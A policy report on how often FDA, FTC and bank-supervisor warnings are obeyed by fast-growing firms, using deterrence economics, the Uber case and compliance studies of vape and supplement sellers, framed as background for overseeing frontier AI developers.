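# Do regulatory warnings restrain fast-growing firms, and what does the answer mean for AI oversight?

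## What is a regulatory warning, and what can follow it?

A regulatory warning is a formal notice from a government agency telling a company that it appears to be breaking the law or running a serious risk, and that it should fix the problem. Regulators usually send one before they use any stronger power. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends warning letters to makers of food, drugs and medical devices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct, sends letters and notices to many kinds of companies, and bank supervisors send written findings to the banks they examine. The FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024) explains that the agency relies on warning letters because it expects most firms to comply voluntarily.

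This expectation is less certain to hold for companies that grow very fast. A regulator has to inspect, write up what it found, wait for a reply, check the repairs and, if they fall short, perhaps go to court. If this takes two years, a company that doubles in size every year will be four times as large by the end. By then more customers are exposed to the problem, the company has more money for lawyers, and any remedy worked out at the start suits a much smaller business. Fast growth happens even in banking. Silicon Valley Bank's assets rose 198 percent over 2019–2021, according to the GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress.

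In this report, fast-growing firms are those whose users, sales or assets multiply in the time a regulator takes to go from finding a violation to issuing a binding order. Governments that oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have to decide how much to rely on warnings and how soon to use stronger measures. Nobody appears to have measured how compliance varies with firms' growth rates, so the available evidence consists of compliance rates for firms in general and histories of particular fast-growing firms.

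### The FDA: from inspection to consent decree

An FDA case against a manufacturer often starts with an inspection. When investigators see conditions that may violate the law, they give the firm's managers a written list of observations, called a Form 483, before they leave. The list does not bind the firm and is not the agency's final decision. The former FDA commissioner Robert Califf writes in *The Much-Feared FDA Form 483* that firms have 15 business days to respond and that the public can find these forms in the agency's online reading room.

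If the response does not satisfy the FDA, a warning letter often follows. Staff are supposed to recommend a letter within 15 working days, and reviewers have another 15 to decide. Officials are meant to send one only for violations that could lead to enforcement if the firm does not correct them. Even so, the agency calls the letter "informal and advisory". Sending it does not commit the agency to act, and in the agency's view a company cannot sue over it. The letter does create a record that the firm had notice, which makes it harder for the firm to plead ignorance later.

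A warning letter carries no fine. The FDA posts the letter on its website and leaves it there unless the agency withdraws or amends it, so the letter at least harms the firm's reputation. Drug makers can lose much more. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Enforcement Trends* (2020) points out that the FDA typically holds back new drug approvals until it is satisfied that the firm has dealt with every issue at the plant. A company with no application pending does not face that pressure.

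The FDA can take enforcement action without warning a firm first, for example when a violation is flagrant or could injure or kill somebody. It also does not have to go further after sending a warning letter. If a firm is unable or unwilling to correct the violations, staff "should consider" stronger action, but they can decide against it. For instance, they may decide not to seize goods because the stock on hand is worth less than the agency's minimum. The FDA can send a close-out letter once it has verified that the firm has made the corrections, but not on the basis of a promise to make them.

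Seizures and injunctions both go through the courts. A seizure takes particular goods out of circulation, while an injunction orders the firm to stop or change what it is doing. A firm can settle an injunction case by signing a consent decree, a binding and public agreement that a judge enters and can enforce through contempt proceedings. *Avoiding FDA Consent Decrees* (2015), by the law firm Venable, explains that this stage may begin with a "sign or sue" letter from the Justice Department, with a draft decree attached. Its example is a dietary supplement company that received a warning letter in 2012. Inspections in 2013 and 2014 found the same types of problem, and notice of the decree came in August 2015, about three years after the letter.

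### The FTC: making the next offence expensive

The FTC starts with weaker powers to penalize companies. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $43,792*, it cannot collect civil penalties for every violation of the FTC Act, the main statute it enforces. It can collect them when a company breaks one of its specific trade rules or an existing order. Much of what the agency does early in a case therefore exposes the company to civil penalties for its next violation.

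The weakest warning is a letter from FTC staff telling a company that its conduct may be unlawful. The letter is not binding. The FTC publishes many of these letters, but the company loses little beyond the publicity and the cost of a reply.

The agency can also send a Notice of Penalty Offenses, which lists practices it has already found unlawful in administrative cases. To win penalties on this basis, the FTC must prove that the company knew the conduct was unfair or deceptive, and that the agency had already ruled so in a written decision other than a consent order. The notice helps to prove knowledge because a company that has received it can hardly deny having seen the list. It is not an accusation, and the FTC can send it to a whole industry at once. In 2021, the National Law Review reported, the FTC sent one notice about fake reviews and misleading endorsements to more than 700 businesses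 and another about graduates' job prospects to 70 for-profit colleges, within about a week.

FTC cases often end in a public consent order. The company accepts binding duties, often for many years, and can face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation if it breaches them. Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $53,088* (2025) dates that figure from January 2025. The same maximum applies to a company that ignores a Notice of Penalty Offenses.

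Because the maximum penalty is set per violation, it can rise as a company grows. If each of 10,000 misled customers counted as one violation, the theoretical maximum would be about $531 million, and it would double if the number of misled customers doubled. But this is the most the FTC can seek in litigation, according to the National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026), and a settlement can be far lower.

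### Bank supervisors: from finding to closure

The Federal Reserve shares most of the supervision of American banks with two other federal agencies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks, while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) also insures deposits. Warnings are routine because examiners visit banks regularly and examine the largest ones effectively continuously.

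The Federal Reserve calls a finding a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if the deficiency is more serious and the bank must fix it as a priority. Counts in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* add up to 457 open findings at the largest institutions at the end of 2025. The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) requires examiners to state the cause, likely consequence and required correction for each finding, and to record management's commitment with dates and the people responsible.

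If the bank does not correct the problem in time, supervisors can take informal or formal enforcement action. The table follows the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), except for the row on closure, which is based on the GAO.

| Step | Who issues it | Does it bind? | Is it public? | What it can cost the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory finding | Examiners | Supervisors require a fix, but the finding is not a court-enforceable order | No | Staff time, a worse rating, escalation |
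| Informal agreement (memorandum of understanding) | The agency and the bank's board | No | No | A broken agreement is strong evidence for a formal order |
| Cease-and-desist order, or consent order if the board agrees to it | The agency | Yes, through a federal court | Yes | Repayments to customers, limits on activities or asset growth; fines for a breach |
| Closure | The authority that chartered the bank; the FDIC can take over as receiver | Yes | Yes | The business itself |

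The OCC normally takes these steps in order, though it can skip any of them. It aims to present a proposed enforcement action to the bank within 180 days of the start of the examination that found the problem. The board then has about 30 days to sign. If the board does not sign a proposed consent order, the OCC files charges, an administrative law judge holds a hearing, the Comptroller rules, and the bank can appeal to a federal court. If the bank is at risk of collapse in the meantime, the OCC can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately.

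The OCC is much more secretive about its warnings than the FDA. With narrow exceptions, it forbids a bank to disclose even the existence of a non-public informal action. Depositors and investors cannot react to a warning they never see, so the bank's reputation does not suffer until a formal order appears.

### How companies respond

A company that receives a warning can comply, work around the demand, contest it, or continue as before.

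A company complies with a warning when it corrects the violation the regulator named. The FDA's test for issuing a close-out letter is a sensible one to borrow because it depends on what the firm has done. Some corrections are easy to undo. A seller can delete a health claim from its website today and restore it next month, so the FDA may decline to close a case based on website changes alone.

A firm works around a demand when it changes just enough that the demand no longer applies, while its business stays the same in substance. It might swap one ingredient for a close relative, rename the product or sell through a new legal entity. A narrow repair can also be a workaround, as when a firm removes the three claims an inspector quoted and knowingly leaves the same claims elsewhere. Venable warns clients about a "risky tendency" to fix only the examples cited in a letter and pass over the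 closing paragraph, where the FDA notes that other violations may exist.

How a firm can contest a regulator's action depends on the type of action. The FDA does not regard a warning letter as something a firm can challenge in court, so firms usually reply in writing, and the agency will generally post the reply online if the firm asks. A bank can appeal a finding within its regulator, or refuse to sign an order and demand a hearing. The disputed conduct may well continue in the meantime.

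Continuing as before includes both firms that never answer and firms that answer politely but change nothing. On Venable's account, the supplement company looks like an example, whatever it may have told the FDA between inspections. Companies also move from one response to another, so a label describes a company only at a particular time.

### When the rule changes instead of the company

A warning can also lapse because the regulator changes its standard, as happened in bank supervision in 2026. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), an April memo to staff, restricted the Federal Reserve's safety-and-soundness findings to deficiencies that have caused significant financial harm or create "a significant probability of significant harm". The Federal Reserve issued a further update in September. Its supervisors had been reviewing existing findings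 since February, closing or downgrading those that did not meet the new standard.

The OCC and the FDIC adopted a similar rule in August, which the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarises. Their examiners may now issue a finding only for imprudent conduct that threatens or has caused material financial harm, or for an actual violation of banking law. The FDIC is also retiring its older types of finding, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the agency will convert the open ones to the new type or close them. Some critics argued that weak policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble. The agencies answered, in the Federal Register (2026), that their supervisory experience did not support this.

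Whoever is right, the change makes the statistics harder to interpret. The Federal Reserve reports that open findings at small and regional banks fell notably in 2025 and kept falling in 2026, partly because of its review. Such a drop combines banks that fixed problems with banks whose supervisors stopped requiring fixes. Guynn and Williams also tell examiners to close a finding as soon as the bank has fixed the deficiency, without testing whether the fix lasts, which makes a closed finding weaker evidence of lasting change.

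### What it means to restrain a firm

A warning could restrain a company by stopping the named violation, changing the company's wider conduct, or slowing its growth. A company can take down a misleading advertisement, keep the sales culture that produced it, and double its revenue the same year. A regulator and somebody worried about the company's overall effect on the public could then fairly disagree about whether the warning succeeded.

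Most of these instruments address only the violation they name. The FDA's close-out letter is the closest to an exception, because a follow-up inspection must also find no other significant violations. The OCC now tells its staff to limit enforcement actions to what is necessary to correct the specific deficiency. Wider change is more plausible under a consent order that imposes new controls and lasts for years, though the company may still do only what the order requires.

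Regulators rarely target growth itself, although they can limit a bank's assets through a cease-and-desist order. But one part of American banking law does make growth a reason for them to act. If a bank has failed to submit or carry out an acceptable plan to meet safety standards, the OCC must order it to correct the deficiency. If the deficiency remains and the bank has had "extraordinary growth" over the past 18 months, the OCC must also take certain additional actions against it.

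## Why would a fast-growing firm ignore a warning?

A warning letter by itself costs a firm little. A firm that cares only about profit will therefore weigh the penalty that might follow against what it earns by carrying on. Economists usually model this choice using Gary Becker's 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted 1974). Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from spending their time and money on something else. He meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, without any special theory of the criminal mind.

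In Becker's notation, an offence brings in an income Y, and with probability p the offender has to pay a penalty worth f. The expected utility of the offence is

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where U is the value the offender places on each outcome. For a firm that is indifferent to risk, every dollar counts the same and the expression reduces to Y − pf. If Y is the extra money the firm makes by continuing instead of stopping, it continues whenever Y is larger than pf, the expected penalty.

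A regulator can therefore deter the firm by making the penalty more likely or larger. A 10 percent increase in the penalty's probability deters a risk-neutral firm as much as a 10 percent increase in its size. Offenders who like risk respond more to the probability, and those who dislike it respond more to the size.

The formula omits time, which is a serious flaw when the firm is growing, because Y keeps rising until the regulator acts while the penalty may stay the same.

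### A worked example

Suppose a company earns $20 million a year from a practice that a regulator has warned it about. If it continues, there is a 90 percent chance that the regulator will impose a $50 million penalty after a two-year case, so the expected penalty is $45 million. If earnings stay flat, the company makes $40 million in those two years, so it does better to stop.

Now suppose that the rate of earnings doubles each year, growing continuously. After t years the company is earning 20 × 2^t million dollars a year, and its total over two years is

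20 × (2² − 1) / ln 2 ≈ $87 million.

The company now gains almost twice the expected penalty by ignoring the warning. Even a certain penalty would not deter it, since the $50 million penalty is still far less than the $87 million gain. At the original odds, the regulator would need a penalty of more than $96 million to deter the company.

The regulator could also act sooner. The growing company's gains pass $45 million after about 16 months, compared with 27 months for the company with flat earnings. If the regulator could order the practice to stop after three months, the growing company would have made only about $5.5 million. A stop order alone would let the company keep that money, so it might still ignore the letter until the order came. But a fine of just over $6 million, at the same 90 percent odds, would be enough to deter it.

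The example assumes no discounting, no repayment of profits and no loss of reputation. Discounting would make ignoring the warning more attractive, because the earnings arrive before the penalty. But if the company also faced a 90 percent chance of having to repay the whole $87 million, its expected cost would be about $123 million and it would stop. A penalty set per violation, like the FTC's, could have a similar effect, though the cost of a damaged reputation is harder to estimate.

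A start-up's limited assets can also weaken the threat of a fine. A company with $10 million in the bank cannot pay a $50 million fine, so that fine may not deter it much more than a $10 million one would. Its founders may also expect to end up either very rich or bankrupt whatever the regulator does.

The example also treats the probability of a penalty as fixed, but some companies try to lower it by growing. Even the company with flat earnings would carry on if the probability fell below 80 percent.

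### Growing too big to ban

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies that make changing the law a significant part of their business plan. Its best-known example is Uber. When Uber arrived, most American cities regulated taxis heavily. They often required a special licence, issued few of them and set fares by formula. Uber needed officials either to change these rules or to leave them unenforced. An earlier draft of the article (Barry and Pollman, 2016) points out that a credible promise not to enforce a law is worth as much to such a company as an amendment.

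These companies start operating first and argue about permission later, usually relying on a generous reading of a law written before the product existed. Uber reportedly ignored a cease-and-desist demand from transit regulators in San Francisco, its first city. In Paris it refused to shut down UberPop after a new law made the service illegal, and it paid its drivers' fines. Barry and Pollman say outsiders can seldom tell whether a company knows it is breaking the law, but they think being right about the law is not the company's first concern.

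The next step is to grow before the regulator can respond, at a loss if necessary. Uber cut fares in San Francisco and Los Angeles by 25 percent and paid drivers the difference. Barry and Pollman quote the technology investor Yishan Wong, who explained the reasoning in a comment on Airbnb, the home-rental company. Wong expected Airbnb to be a viable global business with public support by the time rivals had complained, politicians had debated new rules and officials had begun to enforce them.

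Finally, the company asks its users for help. Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to stop operating in the state immediately. Uber sent its Virginia customers the contact details of the official involved, and within days hundreds had emailed him. The company also hired a team of lobbyists. Within 48 hours, the state's transportation secretary had told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers, and several weeks later officials granted a temporary permit. When New York Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limits on the company, Uber's users and drivers sent city hall more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the city dropped the plan.

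In Becker's terms, growth reduced p, the probability of punishment, in both places. Growth can also help a company get the law changed after it has paid a penalty. The fantasy sports companies DraftKings and FanDuel paid millions to settle investigations and mobilized their users to help secure laws that let them operate, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2017). A company that expects this outcome can treat the settlement as a cost of entering the market.

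Barry and Pollman think the strategy works best for products that can add users cheaply, reach them directly and appeal to both rich and ordinary people. It also works better against city and state officials than in federal court, where judges hold office for life. The file-sharing service Napster gained users from the publicity when the record industry sued it, then lost the case and went bankrupt. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, also went bankrupt after losing in the Supreme Court.

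These histories show that a company can overcome a warning by growing, but not how often this works. Barry and Pollman picked prominent cases, and many start-ups may have ignored a regulator, closed and never made the news. In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter followed Uber through cities, state legislatures and courts and concluded that its politics did not fit existing models of regulation, which is another reason not to treat the company as typical.

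Defiance can also benefit the public. Some laws protect a small group at everyone else's expense, and a company with many users may be the only party with the motive and the means to challenge them. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) also finds opportunities for democratic feedback in this kind of lawbreaking. But Barry and Pollman expect the companies to seek whatever rules suit them best. A popular taxi app could be right to oppose licence quotas and wrong to oppose safety checks, and mass emails from its users would help it fight both.

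### Reasons to comply

Many companies have more to lose than the fine, most directly when they need something from the same regulator, as drug makers awaiting FDA approval do. The regulator has no such leverage over a company that never needed a licence or that started without one.

Managers may also fear personal punishment. A company can pay a fine out of revenue, but its chief executive would have to serve any prison sentence personally. In some states, running an unlicensed money transfer business is a felony, and Barry and Pollman report that this has made mobile payment companies less willing to test the licensing rules. Wong's advice to founders, by contrast, assumed that if the violation was fairly minor, the worst likely outcome was that lawsuits would destroy the company, and its officers would lose little personally beyond the time they had spent.

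A planned share sale probably gives a company more reason to heed a warning. The company has to describe its legal risks to buyers, and an open dispute with a regulator could lower the price or delay the sale. But it can also disclose the problem and carry on. Tesla told investors in its registration statement that its business model depended on permits and approvals from state and local authorities, and that the company might not succeed.

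Business partners can act faster than a regulator. A bank, insurer or app store that worries about its own liability may be able to drop a company within days, without proving anything to a judge. But partners have to know about the warning, so they can't respond this way to a regulator's confidential findings about a bank.

Investors can push a firm to heed a warning or to ignore it. They stand to lose money if a regulator shuts the company down, but venture capitalists may have bought their shares because they expect it to outgrow the rules. Marc Andreessen, who runs a leading venture capital firm, once repeated a lawyer's advice that regulators would fight over who got to regulate bitcoin, and that the investors' job was to "sneak through the fight".

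Shareholders in public companies can create a different problem by expecting steady profits. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) matched workplace injury records with companies' financial results and found significantly higher injury rates at firms that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. The higher rates coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* puts the difference at 5 to 15 percent in the periods when firms were under the most pressure. The finding is a correlation, it concerns injuries rather than violations, and slow-growing companies can feel as much pressure to hit a target as fast-growing ones. Still, it suggests that managers under financial pressure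 let safety decline even when nobody has decided to break a rule.

Bad publicity seems to matter to companies more than its financial cost alone would explain. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws on interviews with executives whose companies had been through public scandals. Few of the companies had lost much money, but the executives cared deeply about their own reputations and their companies'. Publicity can also affect firms that have not been caught. Johnson (2020) found that after the US workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about violators in 2009, other facilities substantially improved their compliance. The agency would have needed 210 more inspections for each press release to get the same improvement.

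Some managers obey because they think they should. Braithwaite's research on nursing homes found managers who made costly improvements where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. When asked why, they said that it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on his experience at the US price control office during the Second World War, that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey too, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. This was an administrator's wartime impression, and the percentages may not apply to other industries. If it is roughly right, though, one conspicuous company that profits from ignoring a warning can weaken compliance among many others.

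### Persuasion first, and how quickly to escalate

Because motives differ so much, Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that regulators begin with persuasion and escalate only if it fails. Persuasion takes few resources, while an inspectorate that prosecutes every mine will spend more time in court than on inspections. Punishing managers who meant to comply can also turn them against the regulator, so that they stop volunteering information and start looking for loopholes.

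The book describes the regulator's options as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the bottom, where inspectors try to persuade firms to comply. The next levels are a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the top, its permanent loss. Firms cooperate at the bottom because they know the regulator can escalate. A well-intentioned firm never faces the harsher measures, and a firm that cares only about money has a reason to behave the same way. If an offence is too lucrative for any fine to deter, the regulator can still prevent it by suspending or revoking the firm's licence.

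The political scientist John Scholz used game theory to model enforcement as a repeated game in which each side can cooperate or cheat. He favoured a tit-for-tat strategy for the regulator, which cooperates until the firm cheats, retaliates at once, and forgives the firm when it complies again. The regulator loses out only in the first round, because after that it punishes cheating.

This works only if rounds are short. In the example above, a regulator that takes two years to retaliate lets the growing company collect $87 million in the first round. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite discuss research by Langbein and Kerwin, which found that firms often do better to negotiate than to comply at once, even when complying would be worth the cost, because bargaining at least postpones the expense. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that higher penalties and more frequent inspections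 can cancel the gains from stalling.

The threat of a penalty can outweigh the profit from ignoring a warning, but growth increases the profit it has to outweigh. Suppose a regulator escalates through four steps and spends six months on each. A company with flat earnings of $20 million a year makes $10 million during every step. A company that starts at the same rate but doubles its earnings each year makes about $12 million during the first step, $17 million during the second, $24 million during the third and $34 million during the fourth. Each new threat has to be about 41 percent larger than the last to keep up. Ayres and Braithwaite advise regulators to give firms plenty of warning and enough time to comply before each escalation. This is fair to an ordinary firm, but it lets a fast-growing one keep earning through its most profitable months.

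Growth can also make regulators less willing to use the severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that a regulator with only one drastic power, such as taking a television station off the air, is seldom willing to use it. Suspending an app is a modest step when it has a thousand users, but a drastic one if it has ten million by the time the regulator reaches that step. Virginia had already ordered Uber to stop when the emails arrived, and the state backed down.

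Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, argue against always starting with the mildest measures. If a risk could be catastrophic, a regulator may have to go straight to its strongest measures. They add that competition and industry culture often influence companies more than regulators do, so a firm may not respond to gradual pressure at all. Where research shows that a group of firms is unlikely to listen to advice, they recommend that the regulator start with stronger measures.

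It is hard to know which firms those are. Ayres and Braithwaite caution against giving up on a company too early, because even ruthless executives sometimes respond to an appeal to their better side, and an unjustified threat can destroy any existing goodwill. But a regulator can measure growth far more easily than motives. It could keep persuasion as the first step for every firm and give a company that is doubling every year weeks to respond instead of months.

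## How often are FDA warning letters obeyed?

No overall compliance rate for FDA warning letters seems to exist. The closest substitute is the share of letters the agency has formally closed, which is 11.7 percent, but this depends on the FDA's workload as well as on what firms do. Researchers who checked warned sellers got very different results. They found that 17 percent of e-cigarette websites sent letters in 2018 had not fully corrected their violations, while at least 35 percent of those sent letters in 2020 and 2021 were still selling a product the FDA had told them to stop selling.

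### Close-out letters

*Inside Warning Letters* (Li and Gibbs, 2025) reviewed 3,678 letters the FDA issued since January 2020. The average letter went out 124 days after the inspection, although the agency's procedures allow only about six weeks. The FDA then took another 19 days on average, and 355 days in one case, to post the letter online, where customers and investors could read it.

The FDA had sent close-out letters for only 431 of the warning letters, or 11.7 percent, after an average of 486 days. In 2011, not long after the FDA introduced close-out letters, the share was 17.8 percent. The FDA had not yet closed any warning letters from 2025, but leaving those out raises the current share only to about 13 percent.

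Adding the two averages gives roughly 610 days, or 20 months, from an inspection to a confirmed correction. A company that doubles in size every year would more than triple in that time.

A firm without a close-out letter may still have obeyed the warning. It may have fixed everything within a month and be waiting for the FDA to verify the corrections, or inspectors may have returned and found a different significant violation.

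FDA inspectors often return late. *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2025), by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department (HHS OIG), examined 769 significant violations at food plants. The FDA reinspected within six months for only 9 percent of them. It took between six months and a year for another 30 percent and more than a year for 52 percent, and it never went back for 8 percent. The pandemic explains only part of the delay, since a 2017 HHS OIG report had already found no follow-up within a year for almost half of significant violations. The FDA has agreed to HHS OIG's recommendation to return sooner, but HHS OIG still lists it as unimplemented.

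Li and Gibbs expect that the great majority of companies with open letters will never have them closed. Only some of those companies will have complied. OFW Law's *FDA Inspector General Report on Progress of FSMA Inspections* reports that three quarters of the food plants that received the FDA's worst inspection rating a second time received it for the same problem. That is one reason to doubt compliance, but the figure covers only plants that failed twice, so it does not show how common repeat failure is.

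### Checking the sellers' websites

Researchers can check compliance without relying on the FDA's records by looking at whether a warned seller still offers the product. This is easiest with online vape shops, because anyone can see what they sell.

In *An Observational Study of Regulatory Violations Related to Online Tobacco Product Marketing* (2024), Apollonio, Dennehy and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 of the 428 letters that the FDA's tobacco centre issued in 2020 and 2021. The sampled letters went to 89 different retailers and listed a website for 57 of them. When the researchers checked these sites between March and July 2022, 10 had closed or become inaccessible and 47 were still active. The FDA had given the retailers 15 days to stop selling the named products, and by the time of the check they had had between 3 and 18 months.

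Of the 47 active sites, 20 still listed at least one of the named products and 13 did not. The researchers could not tell for the other 14, because the photographs were too blurred to read, the product labels faced away, or the shop pages required a password. The FDA's website showed no replies contesting the violations from any of the 89 retailers, so the 20 seem to have kept selling the products without disputing the letters.

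The usual summary of this study is that 43 percent of retailers did not comply. That figure leaves out the 10 closed sites and keeps the 14 unclear ones in the total. Other choices are just as defensible and give different rates:

| Sites counted | Still selling | Stopped | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 47 active sites | 20 (43%) | 13 (28%) | 14 (30%) |
| The 33 active sites with a clear answer | 20 (61%) | 13 (39%) | none |
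| All 57 sites, with closed ones counted as stopped | 20 (35%) | 23 (40%) | 14 (25%) |
| All 57 sites, with closed ones counted as unclear | 20 (35%) | 13 (23%) | 24 (42%) |

Counting the 10 closed sites as stopped makes compliance slightly more common than defiance. The argument for counting them is that a closed shop no longer sells the product, but a site behind a password may still serve its regular customers, and an owner can reopen under another name. Even if all 10 stopped, the share still selling could be from 35 to 60 percent, depending on the 14 unclear sites.

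An earlier study found much better compliance. In *Violation of US regulations regarding online marketing and sale of e-cigarettes*, Nguyen, Dennehy and Tsourounis (2020) followed up 113 letters that the FDA sent to online sellers in 2018, checking each website at least 30 days later. By then 72 sellers (63.7 percent) had fixed every violation, 22 (19.5 percent) had taken their sites down, and 19 (16.8 percent) still had violations.

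Apollonio and colleagues compare their 43 percent with this 17 percent and suggest that enforcement became less effective. However, the 43 percent is a share of active sites, while the 17 percent is a share of all sites, including closed ones. Measured the same way in both studies, non-compliance roughly doubled, from 17 to 35 percent of all sites, or from 21 to 43 percent of active sites.

The violations also differed between the two samples. Nearly all of the 2018 letters concerned sales to minors or marketing that appealed to children. A shop could often fix these problems by changing a picture, a description or an age check, and keep selling the same liquid. In the later sample, 83 percent of the letters cited products that the FDA had never authorized, and a shop could comply only by no longer selling them. This is probably the main reason for the difference in compliance, although neither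 study can prove it. The timing of the checks also matters, because a check after a month or so could miss a seller who took a page down and later put it back.

Even in 2018, many shops that corrected the stated violation kept selling other products that broke the same rules on marketing to minors. A study that checks only the products named in the warning letters will therefore count some shops that changed very little as compliant.

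For *Marketing by online tobacco retailers* (2026), Apollonio, Dennehy and colleagues searched the web in 2022 for phrases a customer might use, such as "buy vapes", and found 97 online sellers that would ship to American customers. The FDA had already notified 67 of them of a violation, so most of the shops an ordinary customer would come across had been warned. The researchers interpret this as a strong predisposition to ignore the rules, but they did not check whether the 67 had stopped selling the products named in their letters.

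### The e-cigarette market after the letters

Even if all these shops had obeyed, it would have had little effect on what teenagers vaped. *Analysis of e-cigarette warning letters issued by the Food and Drug Administration* (2024) covers 303 letters from January 2020 to September 2021, of which 97.4 percent went to small online retailers. About 92 percent of the products the FDA cited were e-liquids, while most young people were using disposable devices or ones with replaceable pods. None of the warned companies had a measurable market share, according to *FDA enforcement likely resulting in minimal impact on e-cigarette accessibility*, Truth Initiative's summary of its own staff's research. The sample therefore includes no company comparable to Juul, the brand that did most to popularize vaping among young people.

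The FDA seems to have written to the sellers it could find most easily, since it identified three quarters of the infractions by reading company websites. Apollonio and colleagues suggest that it focused on missing authorizations for a similar reason. Officials can easily check whether a product is authorized, but they have to argue about whether an advertisement appeals to children.

Thousands of unauthorized e-cigarette products stayed on the market. GAO's *Combating Illicit Substances* (2026) cites a government estimate that more than 6,000 e-cigarette products were available in the United States in June 2024. GAO's *Efforts to Stop the Sale of Thousands of Unauthorized E-Cigarette Products* (2026) reports that the FDA had authorized only 39 by March 2026. These numbers do not measure how often companies obey warning letters, because many of the companies selling these products may never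 have received one.

Stronger enforcement was small relative to the e-cigarette market. The Justice Department, which goes to court on the FDA's behalf, took 88 actions over e-cigarettes in fiscal years 2022 to 2025, 60 of them in 2025. Fifty of the 88 only added a business to a list of non-compliant online sellers, though the Postal Service may refuse to deliver for listed businesses. Department officials told GAO that they rely heavily on referrals from the FDA. The increase in 2025 came after states started reporting sellers themselves.

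The FDA can also seek fines without going through the Justice Department. In May 2024 the FDA (2024) counted more than 550 warning letters to retailers over unauthorized tobacco products and more than 100 complaints seeking fines from retailers, or about one complaint for every five or six letters. The fines sought were typically modest. ECigIntelligence's *US FDA penalises retailers in a continued push to remove unauthorised e-cigs* reports that the agency sought $20,678 from each of ten retailers it accused of selling the popular Elf Bar brand after earlier warnings.

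In Becker's terms, a fine of that size at those odds has an expected cost of about $3,800. A shop that kept selling must have faced a higher than average chance of a fine, because the FDA had no reason to fine the shops that stopped. But even if a fine of $20,678 were certain, it would not deter a shop that expected to earn more than that from the brand before the FDA fined it.

Seizures depend much less on the seller's cooperation than warning letters do. In October 2024 the FDA and the Justice Department took part in an operation that seized 3 million e-cigarettes with an estimated retail value of $76 million.

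### Supplements with a new banned ingredient

A study of dietary supplements had a longer follow-up. NutraIngredients' *Study finds supplements with dodgy ingredients still for sale* (2022) describes how Pieter Cohen of Harvard Medical School and three colleagues traced 31 products that the FDA had named in letters in 2015, 2016 and 2019 for containing one of three prohibited stimulants. In January 2022 they searched for recalls and found one. Nine of the products were still on sale, so they bought a bottle of each and had the contents analysed. Five of the nine contained a prohibited stimulant.

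In most of the five products, the manufacturer had replaced the stimulant named in the letter with a different prohibited one. NutraIngredients reports that one product still contained the original ingredient, while *Outrage of the Month* (Carome, 2022) reports that two did. If compliance means removing the named ingredient, only one or two of the 31 products clearly failed, but if it means selling a legal product, five (16 percent) clearly failed.

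The 22 products that had disappeared are harder to interpret. Some manufacturers presumably withdrew theirs because of the letter. Others may have dropped a product that sold poorly or relaunched it under a new name. The study had no comparison group of products that the FDA had not warned about.

A letter to one manufacturer also does little to restrain other manufacturers. The FDA declared the stimulant DMAA illegal in supplements in 2013, but *Analytical Challenges and Metrological Approaches to Ensuring Dietary Supplement Quality* reports that more than 268 products still listed it on their labels in 2021.

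Sometimes the FDA doesn't know whom to write to. Tucker, Fischer and colleagues (2018), in *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements*, analysed 776 reports of supplements that contained unapproved drugs. From 2012 to 2016, the FDA's warnings identified no company for 69 percent of the products. Over the full decade studied, the agency caught 28 products more than once, and 19 of those contained new unapproved drugs the second or third time. Most of these warnings were recalls or public notices, and very few were warning letters, but the switch to new drugs looks much the same as it does after a letter.

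### When the inspectors come back

Drug manufacturers have stronger reasons to comply. After a failed inspection, the FDA can hold back new approvals and place a foreign manufacturer on import alert, which helps keep its drugs out of the country. The plant's owner may also lose government contracts. FDA's *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance* explains that the failing rating generally stays until inspectors return to the plant and verify the repairs.

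This gives managers a reason to want another inspection. Citeline's *The Quality Lowdown* reports that when pandemic travel restrictions delayed FDA visits, drug companies pressed the agency to re-inspect troubled plants, remotely if necessary. A vape shop that has ignored its letter would be unlikely to ask for another inspection. Some of the drug plants still did badly when the inspectors arrived, even though the companies wanted a clean record.

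Nobody appears to have published a compliance rate for drug plants after a warning letter. The FDA says more than 90 percent of its drug inspections find acceptable compliance, but that figure applies to plants in general, not specifically to those that received letters. The threat of lost approvals does not prevent every violation. The agency sent 105 warning letters to drug plants in fiscal year 2024, the most in five years, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals.

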